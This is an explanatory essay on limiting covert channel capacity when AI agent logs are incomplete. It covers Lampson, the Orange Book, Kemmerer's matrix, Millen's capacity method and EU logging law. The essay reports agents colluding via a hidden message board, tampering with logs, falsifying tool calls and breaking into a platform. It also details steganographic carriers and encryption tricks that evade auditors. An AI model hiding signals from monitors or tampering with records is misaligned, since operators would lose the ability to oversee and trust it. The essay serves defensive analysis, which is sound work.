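# Limiting covert channel bandwidth when an AI agent's activity cannot be fully recorded

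## Covert channels, agent logs and the idea of a tolerable leak

A covert channel is a communication path that lets a program transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. A program that is not allowed to send a secret can sometimes signal it through something nobody built for sending messages, such as how heavily it loads a shared processor. Computer scientists have written about covert channels since 1973. In the 1980s and 1990s, the engineers who built and evaluated computers for the US military developed methods to find these channels, calculate how fast they could carry information, and slow them down. The engineers could not remove every channel, because any two programs that share hardware can affect each other's speed, so they accepted some channels at a low rate.

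AI agents have revived interest in covert channels. An agent is a language model with access to tools and some freedom to plan its own steps. It might look up a customer's purchase history, email a colleague or complete a payment. People who run agents want a record of what the agents did, but that record has gaps. One response is to leave some gaps open and prove that very little information can pass through them.

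### What an agent's log records and what it misses

Agent telemetry is the automatic record of an agent's messages, tool calls, file changes and other actions. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, most of it comes from small pieces of code that developers wrap around the agent's operations. This code writes an entry each time the agent calls a model or a tool.

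Log entries vary widely in how much they record. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts a shallow log, which may contain only the final answer, with detailed telemetry that includes prompts, tool arguments, permission requests, edited files, command outputs and the alternatives the agent rejected. In *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of OpenTelemetry's vendor-neutral standard for monitoring software, the operation name is required, but the text of the messages is "Opt-In" and carries a warning that it probably contains personal data. An operator who follows the defaults may therefore know that the agent called a model and how many tokens the reply took, but not what the messages said.

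Complete telemetry would record every action and every communication path. Wang and colleagues find that existing tools cover an agent's local steps well and its interactions with other agents less consistently. Wrappers record only what passes through the code they surround. Probes at the system's outer boundary record more, but someone must then match each event to an agent and a task. Operators also cannot easily tell how much is missing. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of multi-agent systems, states that in standard telemetry "nothing proves the trace complete". *Auditable Agents* (2026) offers a measure of how many phases of a run the log covers, but acknowledges that the measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded.

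An agent can affect what someone else observes through unrecorded channels, which the log does not capture. A log can also miss communication even when every entry is accurate. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that the agent sent a message but not whether the message included private data. Storing the full text of messages does not solve this problem.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample. An agent reads an incident record and sends a receiver a short message saying which of 16 routes the incident should take. The record also contains a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to routing. Each message has room for one harmless detail with two possible values, such as two interchangeable phrasings. An honest agent picks between them at random, while a dishonest one picks according to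 the private fact. If yes and no are equally common, both agents produce exactly the same mix of messages, and both route every incident correctly. An auditor who reads every message sees no difference, because the auditor does not know which private record each message came from. The receiver knows the convention and can read the private fact from each message.

The researchers also tried a version of this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It drafted up to 16 replies and sent the first one that a public decoding rule would map to the private fact. A decoder recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was only slightly lower than the honest sender's (98.60% against 98.90%). General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the selection rule did much better when it could pool 16 messages, but its performance fell back to near chance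 against a more careful sender built from the same drafts.

### Lampson's bill

This problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a service program that belongs to somebody else. The program needs the customer's confidential data to do its work, and the customer wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a service that leaks data will generally leave no sign of it, whereas one that does its job badly produces wrong results that the customer can notice.

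The operating system can stop the service from writing the data into a file in its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The bill is harder to block, because the service has to charge for its work and the owner has to receive a copy. If the service and its owner have agreed beforehand that an even number of cents means yes and an odd number means no, the service can answer one question about the customer's data by charging $40.16 or $40.17. Both amounts look reasonable. Lampson thought that a suitable restriction on the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reaching zero would take more far-reaching measures.

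Lampson suggested that the customer could determine the bill herself, with the service free to refuse the job, roughly as with an industrial purchase order. For less obvious paths, such as the program's effect on the load of the machine, the operating system would have to make the program behave as the customer specified, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson admitted that this might be very inefficient, and said that a customer who will accept some leakage can bound the capacity of the covert channels instead. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a problem for any bound claimed to cover them all.

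Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, puts AI agents in the place of the service and its owner. If the billing routine is too complicated for the customer to run or check, she can only judge whether a bill looks roughly plausible. She can still set an upper limit on the leak by multiplying the channel's capacity per message by the number of messages. A language model puts her in much the same position, because it is produced by training and has no complete specification that she could check its behaviour against. Schroeder de Witt accepts the limit as sound but denies that it also limits the damage, since a few well-chosen bits can do great harm.

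### Storage channels and timing channels

Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and kept the term "covert channel" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all". Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that researchers later came to apply "covert channel" to storage and timing channels, and "information hiding" to secrets concealed in permitted messages. Recent work on agents mostly uses "covert channel" for both. This broad use fits the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers (1983, revised 1985), which defines a covert channel only by whether the transfer violates the system's security policy. The Orange Book also suggested thresholds for channel speed.

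This makes the policy part of the definition. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US National Computer Security Center handbook, shows that the same signal can be a covert channel under one policy and an authorised message under another. An operator therefore has to specify who may learn what before anyone can count leaks.

Every covert channel has a sender, which encodes the information, and a receiver, which reads it. In a hypothetical deployment, a ticket agent reads a company's customer records and files support tickets with an outside contractor. The contractor is allowed to see the tickets but not to learn anything else from the records. The agent is the possible sender, and someone at the contractor is the possible receiver.

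A storage channel uses a stored value that another party can read, directly or indirectly. Millen recalls learning of his first one just after he had proved mathematically that an experimental secure operating system obeyed its rules about which programs could read and write what. A colleague explained that a program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without that access could notice, without either breaking the rules about reading and writing files.

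The ticket agent can signal more simply, by changing the order of the named fields in a ticket. The contractor's software treats the ticket the same way whatever the order, so the agent can put the product before the region to signal yes and the reverse to signal no. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists field order among the ways an agent can hide data, along with invisible characters and the choice between synonyms. If the log stores the contents of the fields but not their order, it won't show the signal.

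A timing channel conveys information through when an event happens or how long it lasts. In the classic example from Gligor's handbook, two programs share a processor. At each agreed moment, the sender either runs to signal 1 or stays idle to signal 0, and the receiver finds out which by trying to run at the same time. The ticket agent could signal yes by waiting two seconds before filing a ticket, and no by waiting five. The log may well record the exact time of each ticket, but a five-second delay looks like any other slow reply.

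The handbook acknowledges that there is no fundamental theoretical distinction between storage and timing channels. In practice, one can distinguish them by whether the receiver needs a clock. A receiver can read the order of fields at any later date, but must have measured a delay to read it.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, also counts the length of an otherwise legitimate output and the choice of whether to make a call as covert channels. The second is especially hard to close because, as Metere observes, an agent with permission to send messages can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

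### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log2(*n*) bits. Suppose each ticket has a category field with 8 values and the agent can pick any of them freely. The choice carries log2(8) = 3 bits, the same as three yes-or-no answers, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

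The category field can carry at most 3 bits per ticket, and it carries less if the ticket's text restricts which category the agent can choose. For example, someone may notice if the text describes a broken printer and the category is "billing".

Signals can also get garbled on the way. Mutual information is the average number of bits that what is received reveals about what was sent:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

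X is what the sender sent and Y is what the receiver saw. H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that is left afterwards. With 8 equally likely categories and no interference, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 0, and the mutual information is 3 bits. Now suppose that software between the agent and the contractor sorts the categories into four pairs and, by a coin toss on each ticket, swaps the category for its partner or leaves it alone. The contractor can narrow the original choice down to two and no further. One bit of uncertainty is left, and the mutual information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. (The swapping would also spoil the tickets, of course. Countermeasures usually cost something.)

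Pandey and colleagues also measure a leak by mutual information, with the private record as X and the message as Y. In their routing example, the harmless detail shares 0 bits with the private fact when the agent is honest and 1 bit when it isn't, although the messages look the same either way.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel, which a defender does not know in advance. The defender therefore works with capacity, the greatest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably, whatever code the sender uses. For a simple channel, capacity is the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing the inputs. It is measured in bits per second or bits per message. The older literature calls it bandwidth, which Gligor describes as an abuse of a term from analog communication. The capacity left after countermeasures is the residual capacity. For the category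 field, random swapping reduces capacity from 3 bits per ticket to a residual 2 bits, so a hundred tickets would carry at most 200 bits through that field instead of 300.

Noise lowers a channel's capacity but does not necessarily reduce it to zero. Lampson pointed out that a sender with a good code can get data through reliably if it has any effect on the system, though a smaller effect makes this slower. But a defender who limits capacity does not have to guess the code or recognise a suspicious message, which is roughly what the monitors in the routing experiment had to do.

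### Possible senders and trusted parts

The sender may be an agent following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, document or tool result. Such an agent needs no motive of its own. Metere assumes that the agent is already following planted instructions. In his threat model, the attacker controls what the agent tries to send and when, and knows how the defence works. The receiver is the attacker or an accomplice who can see the agent's output.

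An agent might also have aims its operators did not intend. This matters for a capacity limit because the agent can look through everything it has read and decide for itself which fact to send with the bits it has.

A covert channel can also run between two cooperating agents, one sending and one receiving, such as an assistant on a user's device and a cloud service that it hands work to. They need a shared convention, and Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. Agents that were supposed to be separate have cooperated in practice. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat in a test. Their efforts included attempts to tamper with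 logs.

For a long time, people asked whether anyone exploits covert channels. Millen reports that Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had tried, answered "Yes." Millen also lists the obstacles: an attacker had to plant a program that would find sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a second program running at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. An agent lowers some of these obstacles because it already has access to the data and sends messages, and a paragraph on a web page may replace the planted program.

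Defending against any of these senders requires trustworthy logging and release software that the agent cannot alter. The logging software writes the record, and the release software controls when and in what form the agent's messages reach the outside world. Lampson likewise needed a trusted operating system. Gligor's handbook leaves out channels that only administrators could exploit, on the ground that administrators have easier ways to leak. The log tampering that Greenblatt describes suggests that operators have to actively prevent agents from altering this software. If an agent can alter the release software, a capacity calculated for that software is no longer valid.

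Few of the people now designing such systems expect to eliminate leaks entirely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls it "likely futile" to try to make it impossible for even single bits to escape. *AgenticOS* aims for leaks slow enough to model and monitor. Metere wants the capacity low enough that stealing a password or a customer record at a useful rate becomes infeasible, and wants it measured so that others can check the claim. These designs suggest that an operator whose log has gaps might make up for the missing records by showing that the unrecorded channels carry very little. Would that be enough for her to accept the gaps, and against which of these senders?

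## What a bandwidth limit can replace in an agent's log, and what it cannot

How far a bandwidth limit can replace a log depends on what the log is for. Gligor's handbook defines an audit trail as a chronological record used to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events. NIST (1997), the US standards agency, also lists individual accountability among its purposes, and compares an audit trail to "a kind of insurance policy", which an organisation maintains but consults only when something has gone wrong. An operator of AI agents may want a log to detect misuse, identify who was responsible, reconstruct what happened, discourage misuse or comply with the law. A bandwidth limit can make up for leaks that nobody detects, but it does much less for the other purposes.

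### Detecting, attributing, reconstructing and deterring

Suppose the company's release software limits what the contractor can learn from each ticket, beyond its proper content, to 1 bit. If the ticket agent files 100 tickets a week, the contractor can learn at most 100 bits a week about the rest of the customer records, even if nobody ever reviews a ticket. The limit can therefore replace leak detection if the company can tolerate leaking 100 bits a week, which is enough for three ten-digit phone numbers.

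Even with a bandwidth limit, the company gets no warning that an agent is following planted instructions. The agent will keep leaking information at the permitted rate and may do other things the limit does not cover. If a log exposed the agent in its first week, the company could shut it down.

A bandwidth limit can sometimes rule out an agent as the source of a leak. Suppose the phone numbers of 1,000 customers turn up for sale. If the digits are random, the numbers amount to about 33,000 bits, which the ticket agent would need more than six years to leak at 100 bits a week. The company can then look for the leak elsewhere, unless the thief already knew most of the numbers or the agent has a channel that the company missed and so did not limit. The company still needs a log to find out who read the numbers and on whose instructions.

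A bandwidth limit gives investigators reconstructing events only the maximum amount of information that could have leaked. After a week of 100 tickets, the contractor may have learned nothing, or may have three customers' phone numbers. The company can't tell which customers those would be, so if it wants to warn the people affected, it will have to warn every customer.

A log may deter people who expect it to expose them, whereas a limit reduces what they would gain from using a covert channel. An agent following planted instructions has no reason to fear exposure, and the attacker who planted them needs to worry about the log only if it leads back to him. An agent with aims of its own might behave better if it expects someone to read the log, or it might try to change the log. A limit has the advantage of working whatever the sender expects, as long as the agent cannot alter the software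 that enforces it.

### Harm that sends no information

A capacity limit restricts what a receiver can learn. An agent can delete the customer database or introduce a fault into the company's code without signalling to anyone, so even a limit of zero bits would not prevent either.

A company is likely to notice a deleted database, just as Lampson's customer could notice bad work. But without a record, the company may not know which agent deleted it or when, and a small code change could go unnoticed for months.

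An agent can also do harm through messages it is allowed to send. The ticket agent might ask the contractor to reset a customer's password. The request uses no covert channel, and the contractor's job is to act on tickets. The company would need a copy of the ticket, and probably a record of what prompted it, to see that no customer had asked for the reset.

Covert channels can carry commands as well as secrets. In one of Gligor's examples, a company's accounts payable program contains hidden code, and a user with no authority over payments signals to that code through a covert channel, causing the program to print unauthorised cheques. If the hidden code already specified the payee and the amount, a single bit would be enough to trigger it. A bandwidth limit would restrict how much detail the user could send, but not how much money the program pays out.

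Even if an agent's channels can carry very little information, an operator needs a record of the actions that change things, such as file edits, payments and changes to access rights. But a bandwidth limit can make up for missing details about how the agent worded, ordered or timed what it was allowed to send.

### The Orange Book's figure in place of a record

The Orange Book required both logs and capacity figures. Its covert channel requirements began at class B2, in the upper half of its scale for grading systems. Developers of a B2 system had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each one they found. From class B3 upwards, they also had to look for timing channels. Gligor describes the purpose of these requirements as finding the channels, determining their bandwidth, handling them under a clear policy, and producing evidence that the developers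 had followed the policy.

Two of the requirements dealt with records. The system had to be able to audit the events that someone might use to exploit the storage channels the developers had identified. If the audit could not detect the use of one of these channels, the developers had to state the channel's bandwidth in the design documentation instead. Gligor adds that they should justify why they could not audit it.

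Gligor leaves it to the accreditor, the official who approves a system for use in a particular setting, to decide how much bandwidth is acceptable there. The bandwidth figure was meant to inform that decision. Even when nobody can detect the use of a channel, the accreditor can still compare its bandwidth with the value of the information on the system.

This is a limited precedent for leaving a gap in an agent's log. It covered only channels that the developers knew about. They had to state a channel's bandwidth, but the bandwidth did not have to be low, and the Orange Book's numerical thresholds were only guidelines. Stating a figure for one channel also did not excuse the developers from making the others auditable. By analogy, the company could leave the order of a ticket's fields out of its log if it had worked out how many bits the order could carry, but it would still have to log the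 tickets.

Limiting a channel's bandwidth can also help auditors, because a slower channel takes longer to leak a given secret, and Gligor expects an audit to be more likely to catch a long leak. But some countermeasures make auditing harder. Random noise lowers a channel's capacity, but Gligor considers a noisy channel harder to audit correctly than a noiseless one. If the release software shuffled the fields on some tickets, an auditor would struggle to tell the agent's signals from the software's shuffling in the finished tickets, so the log would have to keep the agent's original order.

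### Why auditing covert channels is difficult

Gligor treats auditing mainly as a deterrent. It leaves a known channel open but discourages people from using it, which works only if they can be sure the audit will catch them. The log therefore has to contain enough to identify each use of the channel, the sender and the receiver. Users must not be able to bypass the audit, and it must not produce false alarms. The Orange Book required systems to be able to audit covert channels but didn't require anyone to audit them, which Gligor thinks made the threat of being caught less convincing.

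Even a diligent auditor who sees that a program sent a certain sequence of zeros and ones generally cannot tell what it means, because the sender can encrypt information before leaking it. She also cannot distinguish a message from noise. According to Gligor, the only patterns she could safely classify as noise are constant streams of zeros or ones.

The ticket agent could do something similar if it shared a secret list of random coin tosses with someone at the contractor. For each ticket, the agent would reverse its signal if the next toss on the list was heads, and the receiver would reverse it back. The product would then come first on about half of the tickets, whatever the customer records contained. An auditor with every ticket and every record, but without the list, would find no connection between the field order and the records. The field order would still carry up to 1 bit per ticket.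 Encryption does not increase that figure, so a capacity limit applies whether or not the leak is encrypted.

Covert use can also look like ordinary use. In Millen's disk quota channel, the receiver can check whether the quota is used up by trying to create a file. If the attempt fails because the quota is full, the log contains an error, and an auditor can infer that the program read the channel. If it succeeds, the log shows a new file, which the program may have created because it needed one, to test the quota, or to use up space and send a signal of its own. Creating a file can both use up quota and test it, so the auditor may confuse the sender with the receiver.

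Two programs can make their messages harder to detect by using several channels at once. Suppose an operation can fail because either of two shared resources has run out, and the system reports which one. The sender uses up one resource to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. An auditor who examines each resource separately finds the same error repeated, which looks like noise, because the message is in the order of the two errors.

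The audit records of the time also lacked some necessary information. They identified the program, the file, their security levels, the type of operation and whether it had succeeded, but had no field for the shared resource that carried the signal. Gligor refers to solutions that he and Shieh published in 1990 for storage channels in the Secure Xenix operating system. These involved recording more, so better logs could overcome part of the problem.

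Better logs do not help with every timing channel. Two programs on separate processors can signal through shared memory, because one program's memory use can delay the other's. Auditing this channel would require logging individual memory accesses, and Gligor calls auditing impractical in such cases.

### The case for recording as much as possible

An operator can record a signal without recognizing it, but she can't deliberately limit a channel unless she knows it exists. A log that keeps every ticket exactly as the agent sent it, with precise times, may contain signals in forms that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the company learns a year later, from a former employee of the contractor, that putting the product before the region meant yes. It can decode the old tickets and compare them with the customer records to find out whose information leaked. If the agent encrypted its signals,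 the company also needs the secret list to do this. If the company had stored only the contents of the fields, it would have lost the evidence, and if it had also overlooked field order as a channel, it would not have limited the leak either.

The investigation into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI platform, illustrates how useful such records can be. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their reasoning, and on the contents of a software cache that the agents had used as a message board. By matching messages with transcripts, the investigators could reconstruct the main sequence of events, trace which agents had worked together and examine the agents' stated reasons.

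The cache contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that the agents had shared. Nobody had designed the cache to carry messages or keep a record of them, so an operator who kept only records with an obvious purpose might have thrown them away.

The investigators also used the two sets of records to estimate what was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This partly solves the problem that *AUDITA* raised, that a standard trace contains no proof of its own completeness. The method works only for activity that left a mark in at least one of the records, and the investigators also found signs that agents had communicated elsewhere.

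The records had other faults. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out less obvious ones. Recording more also does not guarantee that anyone will be able to make sense of it. The material was far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

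A capacity limit on the cache might have kept the agents from organising on such a scale, if someone had already identified the cache as a channel. But the investigators could not have used a capacity figure to work out what the agents had done or why. For an incident like this one, where the main harm was a break-in rather than a slow leak, I would not replace the transcripts with any limit.

### The record-keeping duty in Article 12

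Some operators will have a legal duty to keep logs. Under the European Commission's text of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. For remote biometric identification systems, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

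This duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

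The ticket agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants probably would. The screening agent's operator could not satisfy Article 12 with a bandwidth limit, because the article requires the ability to record events and a bandwidth limit does not record any.

Article 12 asks for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", not complete telemetry. An operator might argue that the order of the fields in a message is not a relevant event if it can carry only one bit, and use the capacity figure as evidence. Regulators have not yet had to rule on such an argument. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible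 for what, or from poor human oversight. A limit on covert channel bandwidth would not help with those failures. At most, it could justify leaving particular details out of the log, and the operator would need to list the unrecorded channels and the capacity of each, much like the documentation that the Orange Book required.

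## Finding the unrecorded channels and calculating their capacity

To limit what an agent can leak, an operator needs to list the agent's channels and estimate how much information each can carry. Methods for both date from the 1980s, and the ticket agent is simple enough to apply them by hand.

From here on, the ticket agent may file one ticket a minute. Each ticket has one of 8 categories, a 100-word summary and a release second, which is the whole second within the minute at which the ticket goes out. The agent chooses the release second. The release software numbers the tickets in sequence and puts them all on the same form, so the agent can no longer signal through the order of the fields. The company's log keeps each ticket's category and minute, but not its release second or wording.

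### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, complained that most methods for finding covert channels were ad hoc and gave little assurance that a search had found every channel. He proposed a table that an analyst can fill in from an English description of the system, a formal specification or the program code. The UC Davis course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still lists the method among four approaches to detecting covert channels.

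The analyst first lists everything that more than one process (a running program) can read or change. She divides each item into attributes, because two processes may see different aspects of it. For example, one may be able to learn only whether a file is locked, and another only its size. The attributes become the rows of the table, and the operations that processes can perform become the columns. She then reads the description of each operation and writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description, "if" and "checks" usually indicate a read, while "set" and "replace" indicate a modification.

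Some operations read data indirectly. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of who is logged in. A second operation reads only that record, but a change in the record might reveal something about a password. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column. She repeats this step until there is nothing left to add, a process called taking the transitive closure.

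Here is the matrix for the ticket agent, with indirect readings in brackets. The agent's context is the text the language model works from, including any customer records the agent has looked up.

| Attribute | Agent looks up a customer | Agent files a ticket | Contractor receives a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | R | (R) | (R) |
| Agent's context | M | R | (R) |
| Category | | M | R |
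| Summary wording | | M | R |
| Release second | | M | R |
| Ticket number | | R, M | R |

The contractor's column has an R for the customer database, even though the contractor never opens it. Looking up a customer changes the agent's context, the agent reads that context when it sets the category, and the contractor reads the category. The same reasoning applies to the wording and the release second.

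Kemmerer then gives four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to make it change, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and they must have some way to start communicating and stay in step. The category and the wording meet all four conditions, and staying in step is easy because the tickets arrive one at a time. For a timing channel, both parties also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits to see a change. The release second meets these conditions because the agent decides when in the minute the contractor sees a new ticket.

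One of Kemmerer's rules does not work well for agents. He ignores channels between processes that are allowed to communicate directly, and so does Gligor. This made sense on a military computer, where the policy specified which programs could send information to which others. The ticket agent is allowed to send tickets to the contractor, so an analyst who applied the rule literally would dismiss every row of the matrix. But the company's policy restricts what the tickets may reveal, so the analyst has to check, for each attribute, whether the agent could vary it to reveal more than the ticket is supposed to.

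### Potential channels and real ones

A row with an M in the agent's column and an R in the contractor's marks only a potential channel. It becomes a real one if someone can describe how the agent would use it to send a signal. According to Kemmerer, this last step takes imagination and insight into the system.

Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of Unix that has a table of open files with a limited number of slots. A program can signal by filling the table, because another program will then fail to open a file. Starting a new process also changes the table, but only by raising a counter on an existing entry. This does not use up a slot, so a sender cannot signal that way. A matrix that treats the table as a single attribute would still show an M for this operation.

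The ticket number is a similar case. Filing a ticket changes the number and the contractor can see it, but it always goes up by one, so the contractor learns nothing it couldn't learn by counting tickets. That would change if the agent also filed tickets with a second contractor and the software numbered both sets in one sequence. A gap in the numbers would then show the first contractor how many tickets had gone to the second. Gligor describes a real channel of this kind, in which the system numbers new processes in sequence. The receiver starts two processes and checks whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, the sender has started one in between. He estimates that this channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. The company should therefore keep the ticket number on its list, with a note of why the agent can't currently use it.

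Some automated tools trace how information flows through a program and report every flow they cannot prove legal. They can produce so many false alarms that the real channels are hard to find. Gligor reports that one such tool flagged 117 flows as illegal in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false alarms. In an analysis of a larger secure system, Honeywell's SCOMP, only 14 of 68 suspicious flows led to covert channels. The matrix avoids many of these false alarms because the analyst does not have to assign a fixed security level to every internal variable. But she may have to rule out by hand some potential channels that a flow-tracing tool could eliminate automatically.

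### Checking the list against published carriers

An analyst can miss a row because she did not realize an agent could vary that feature. Published lists of carriers, the message features in which an agent can hide data, are useful for checking for omissions.

Metere lists sixteen covert channels. Nine hide data in text, using three kinds of invisible character, look-alike letters, spacing, repeated punctuation, the order of fields, blocks of encoded data, and the choice of words and grammar. Two use the timing and size of messages. The other five apply only to agents that can send images or audio. An agent can hide data in the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels, in the overall brightness of each image in a series, or in the order of the images. In audio, it can use tones too high for people to hear, or turn the data into audible sounds that might pass for music.

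The list shows that the agent controls more than the summary's wording. The Cyrillic letter *о* looks the same as the Latin *o* but has a different character code. If a 100-word summary contained 30 of these letters, the agent could choose either version each time and send 30 bits without changing what a human reader sees. The example therefore also requires that the release software accept only standard Latin letters, ordinary punctuation and single spaces.

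Size does not need its own row here because the contractor reads the whole summary and learns nothing more from its length. Size would be a separate channel for an eavesdropper who could see how large an encrypted ticket was but not read its contents. The analyst therefore needs to list the channels with a particular receiver in mind.

The ticket agent cannot attach files, which rules out the image and audio carriers. If it could, they would carry far more hidden data than the rest of the ticket. An image of a million pixels with one bit hidden in each would carry a million bits.

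*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) covers some of the same carriers but adds the arguments an agent passes to its tools and the choice between plans that achieve the same goal. If either of two repair procedures could reasonably suit a customer's problem, the agent can signal by choosing between them, even if it has no freedom over the wording. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an attacker can see, which may include retrieved evidence, tool arguments, text that a tool returns and a trace of the agent's steps, as well as the agent's final answer. If the company shared the trace with the contractor to help fix a fault, the trace would need its own rows in the matrix, even though it began as part of the record.

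These lists mostly cover what an agent puts into its outputs. If the agent and the contractor's software ran on the same machine, they could also signal through processor load or disk space, as programs did in the 1970s. Metere's list covers outgoing messages, so it would probably not have led anyone to the software cache that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. An operator should also compare the matrix with the older catalogues of operating system channels.

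### Adding up the ticket agent's choices

The category gives the agent a choice of 8 values, or 3 bits, as before. The release second gives it 60 choices, or log2(60) ≈ 5.9 bits. For the wording, suppose the summary has 20 places where the agent can use either of two synonyms, and everything else is fixed. The agent can then choose among 2^20, or about a million, versions of the summary, which gives it 20 bits.

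| Attribute | Number of choices | Bits per ticket | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 8 | 3.0 | The category |
| Release second | 60 | 5.9 | Only the minute |
| Summary wording | 1,048,576 | 20.0 | Nothing |
| Total | 503,316,480 | 28.9 | |

At one ticket a minute, the total is 28.9 bits a minute, or 0.48 bit per second. The million-bit image would hold as much data as 24 days of tickets. Of the 28.9 bits, 3 are in the log and 25.9 are in details that the log does not keep.

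The capacities add up because the numbers of choices multiply. There are 8 × 60 × 1,048,576, or about 503 million, possible tickets, and log2 of that is 28.9. Tailor estimates a rough upper limit for agents in the same way, by adding the bits from tool names, the order of data fields and the choice between plans. Gligor recommends adding the capacities of channels that a sender can use in parallel, although the Orange Book did not require it. If some combinations are impossible, perhaps because certain words never appear in a billing ticket, the true capacity is lower than the sum, which is acceptable for an upper bound. The option of filing no ticket adds only one to the 503 million, so its effect is negligible.

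The 20 bits for wording are the least certain part of the calculation. Real text allows many more choices than 20 pairs of synonyms. If the summary had five sentences that made sense in any order, they could be arranged in 120 ways, which would add 6.9 bits. The agent might also choose which details of the fault to mention. So 28.9 bits is an upper bound only for a ticket as restricted as the example assumes.

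Tailor gives operators a mathematical reason not to rely on an agent using only a small fraction of these choices. If an agent can choose freely among M acceptable alternatives, and the receiver can reliably tell which one it chose, the agent can send at least about log2(M) bits. With a million acceptable versions of the summary, an agent that shares a codebook with someone at the contractor can send about 20 bits in every ticket.

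### Millen's method for signals of different lengths

Every ticket takes one minute of the agent's schedule, so dividing the bits per ticket by 60 gives the rate in bits per second. The calculation is harder when some signals take longer than others. Suppose the company dropped the one-a-minute rule and the agent sent identical tickets, leaving a gap of two seconds between them to signal 0 and five seconds to signal 1. A message of mostly 0s would take less time than one of mostly 1s.

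Gligor's handbook presents a solution that Millen published in 1989, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the sender can choose among N(t) different messages that last exactly *t* seconds, the choice conveys up to log2 N(t) bits. The capacity is the limit of log2 N(t) divided by *t* as *t* grows without bound.

For the two gaps, every message of length *t* begins with either a two-second or a five-second gap, followed by a shorter message that fills the remaining time:

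N(t) = N(t − 2) + N(t − 5)

By this count, 23 messages last exactly 20 seconds and 112,004 last exactly a minute. In the long run, N(t) grows by a constant factor *x* every second. Replacing N(t) with x^t and dividing by x^t gives

1 = x^−2 + x^−5

The solution is x = 1.237, so the agent can send log2(x) = 0.306 bits per second. If it used both gaps equally often, it would send one bit every 3.5 seconds on average, or only 0.286 bits per second. It reaches the higher rate with a code that uses the short gap about 65% of the time.

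In many operating system channels, the time a signal takes also depends on the signal before it. Gligor's worked example uses the inode table in Secure Xenix, which has a limited number of slots for files in use. The sender fills the table to signal 1 or leaves a slot free to signal 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. On the IBM PS/2 that Gligor used, opening a file took 12 milliseconds whether or not the attempt succeeded, and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. For each bit, the processor also had to switch from the sender to the receiver and back, and each switch took 3 milliseconds.

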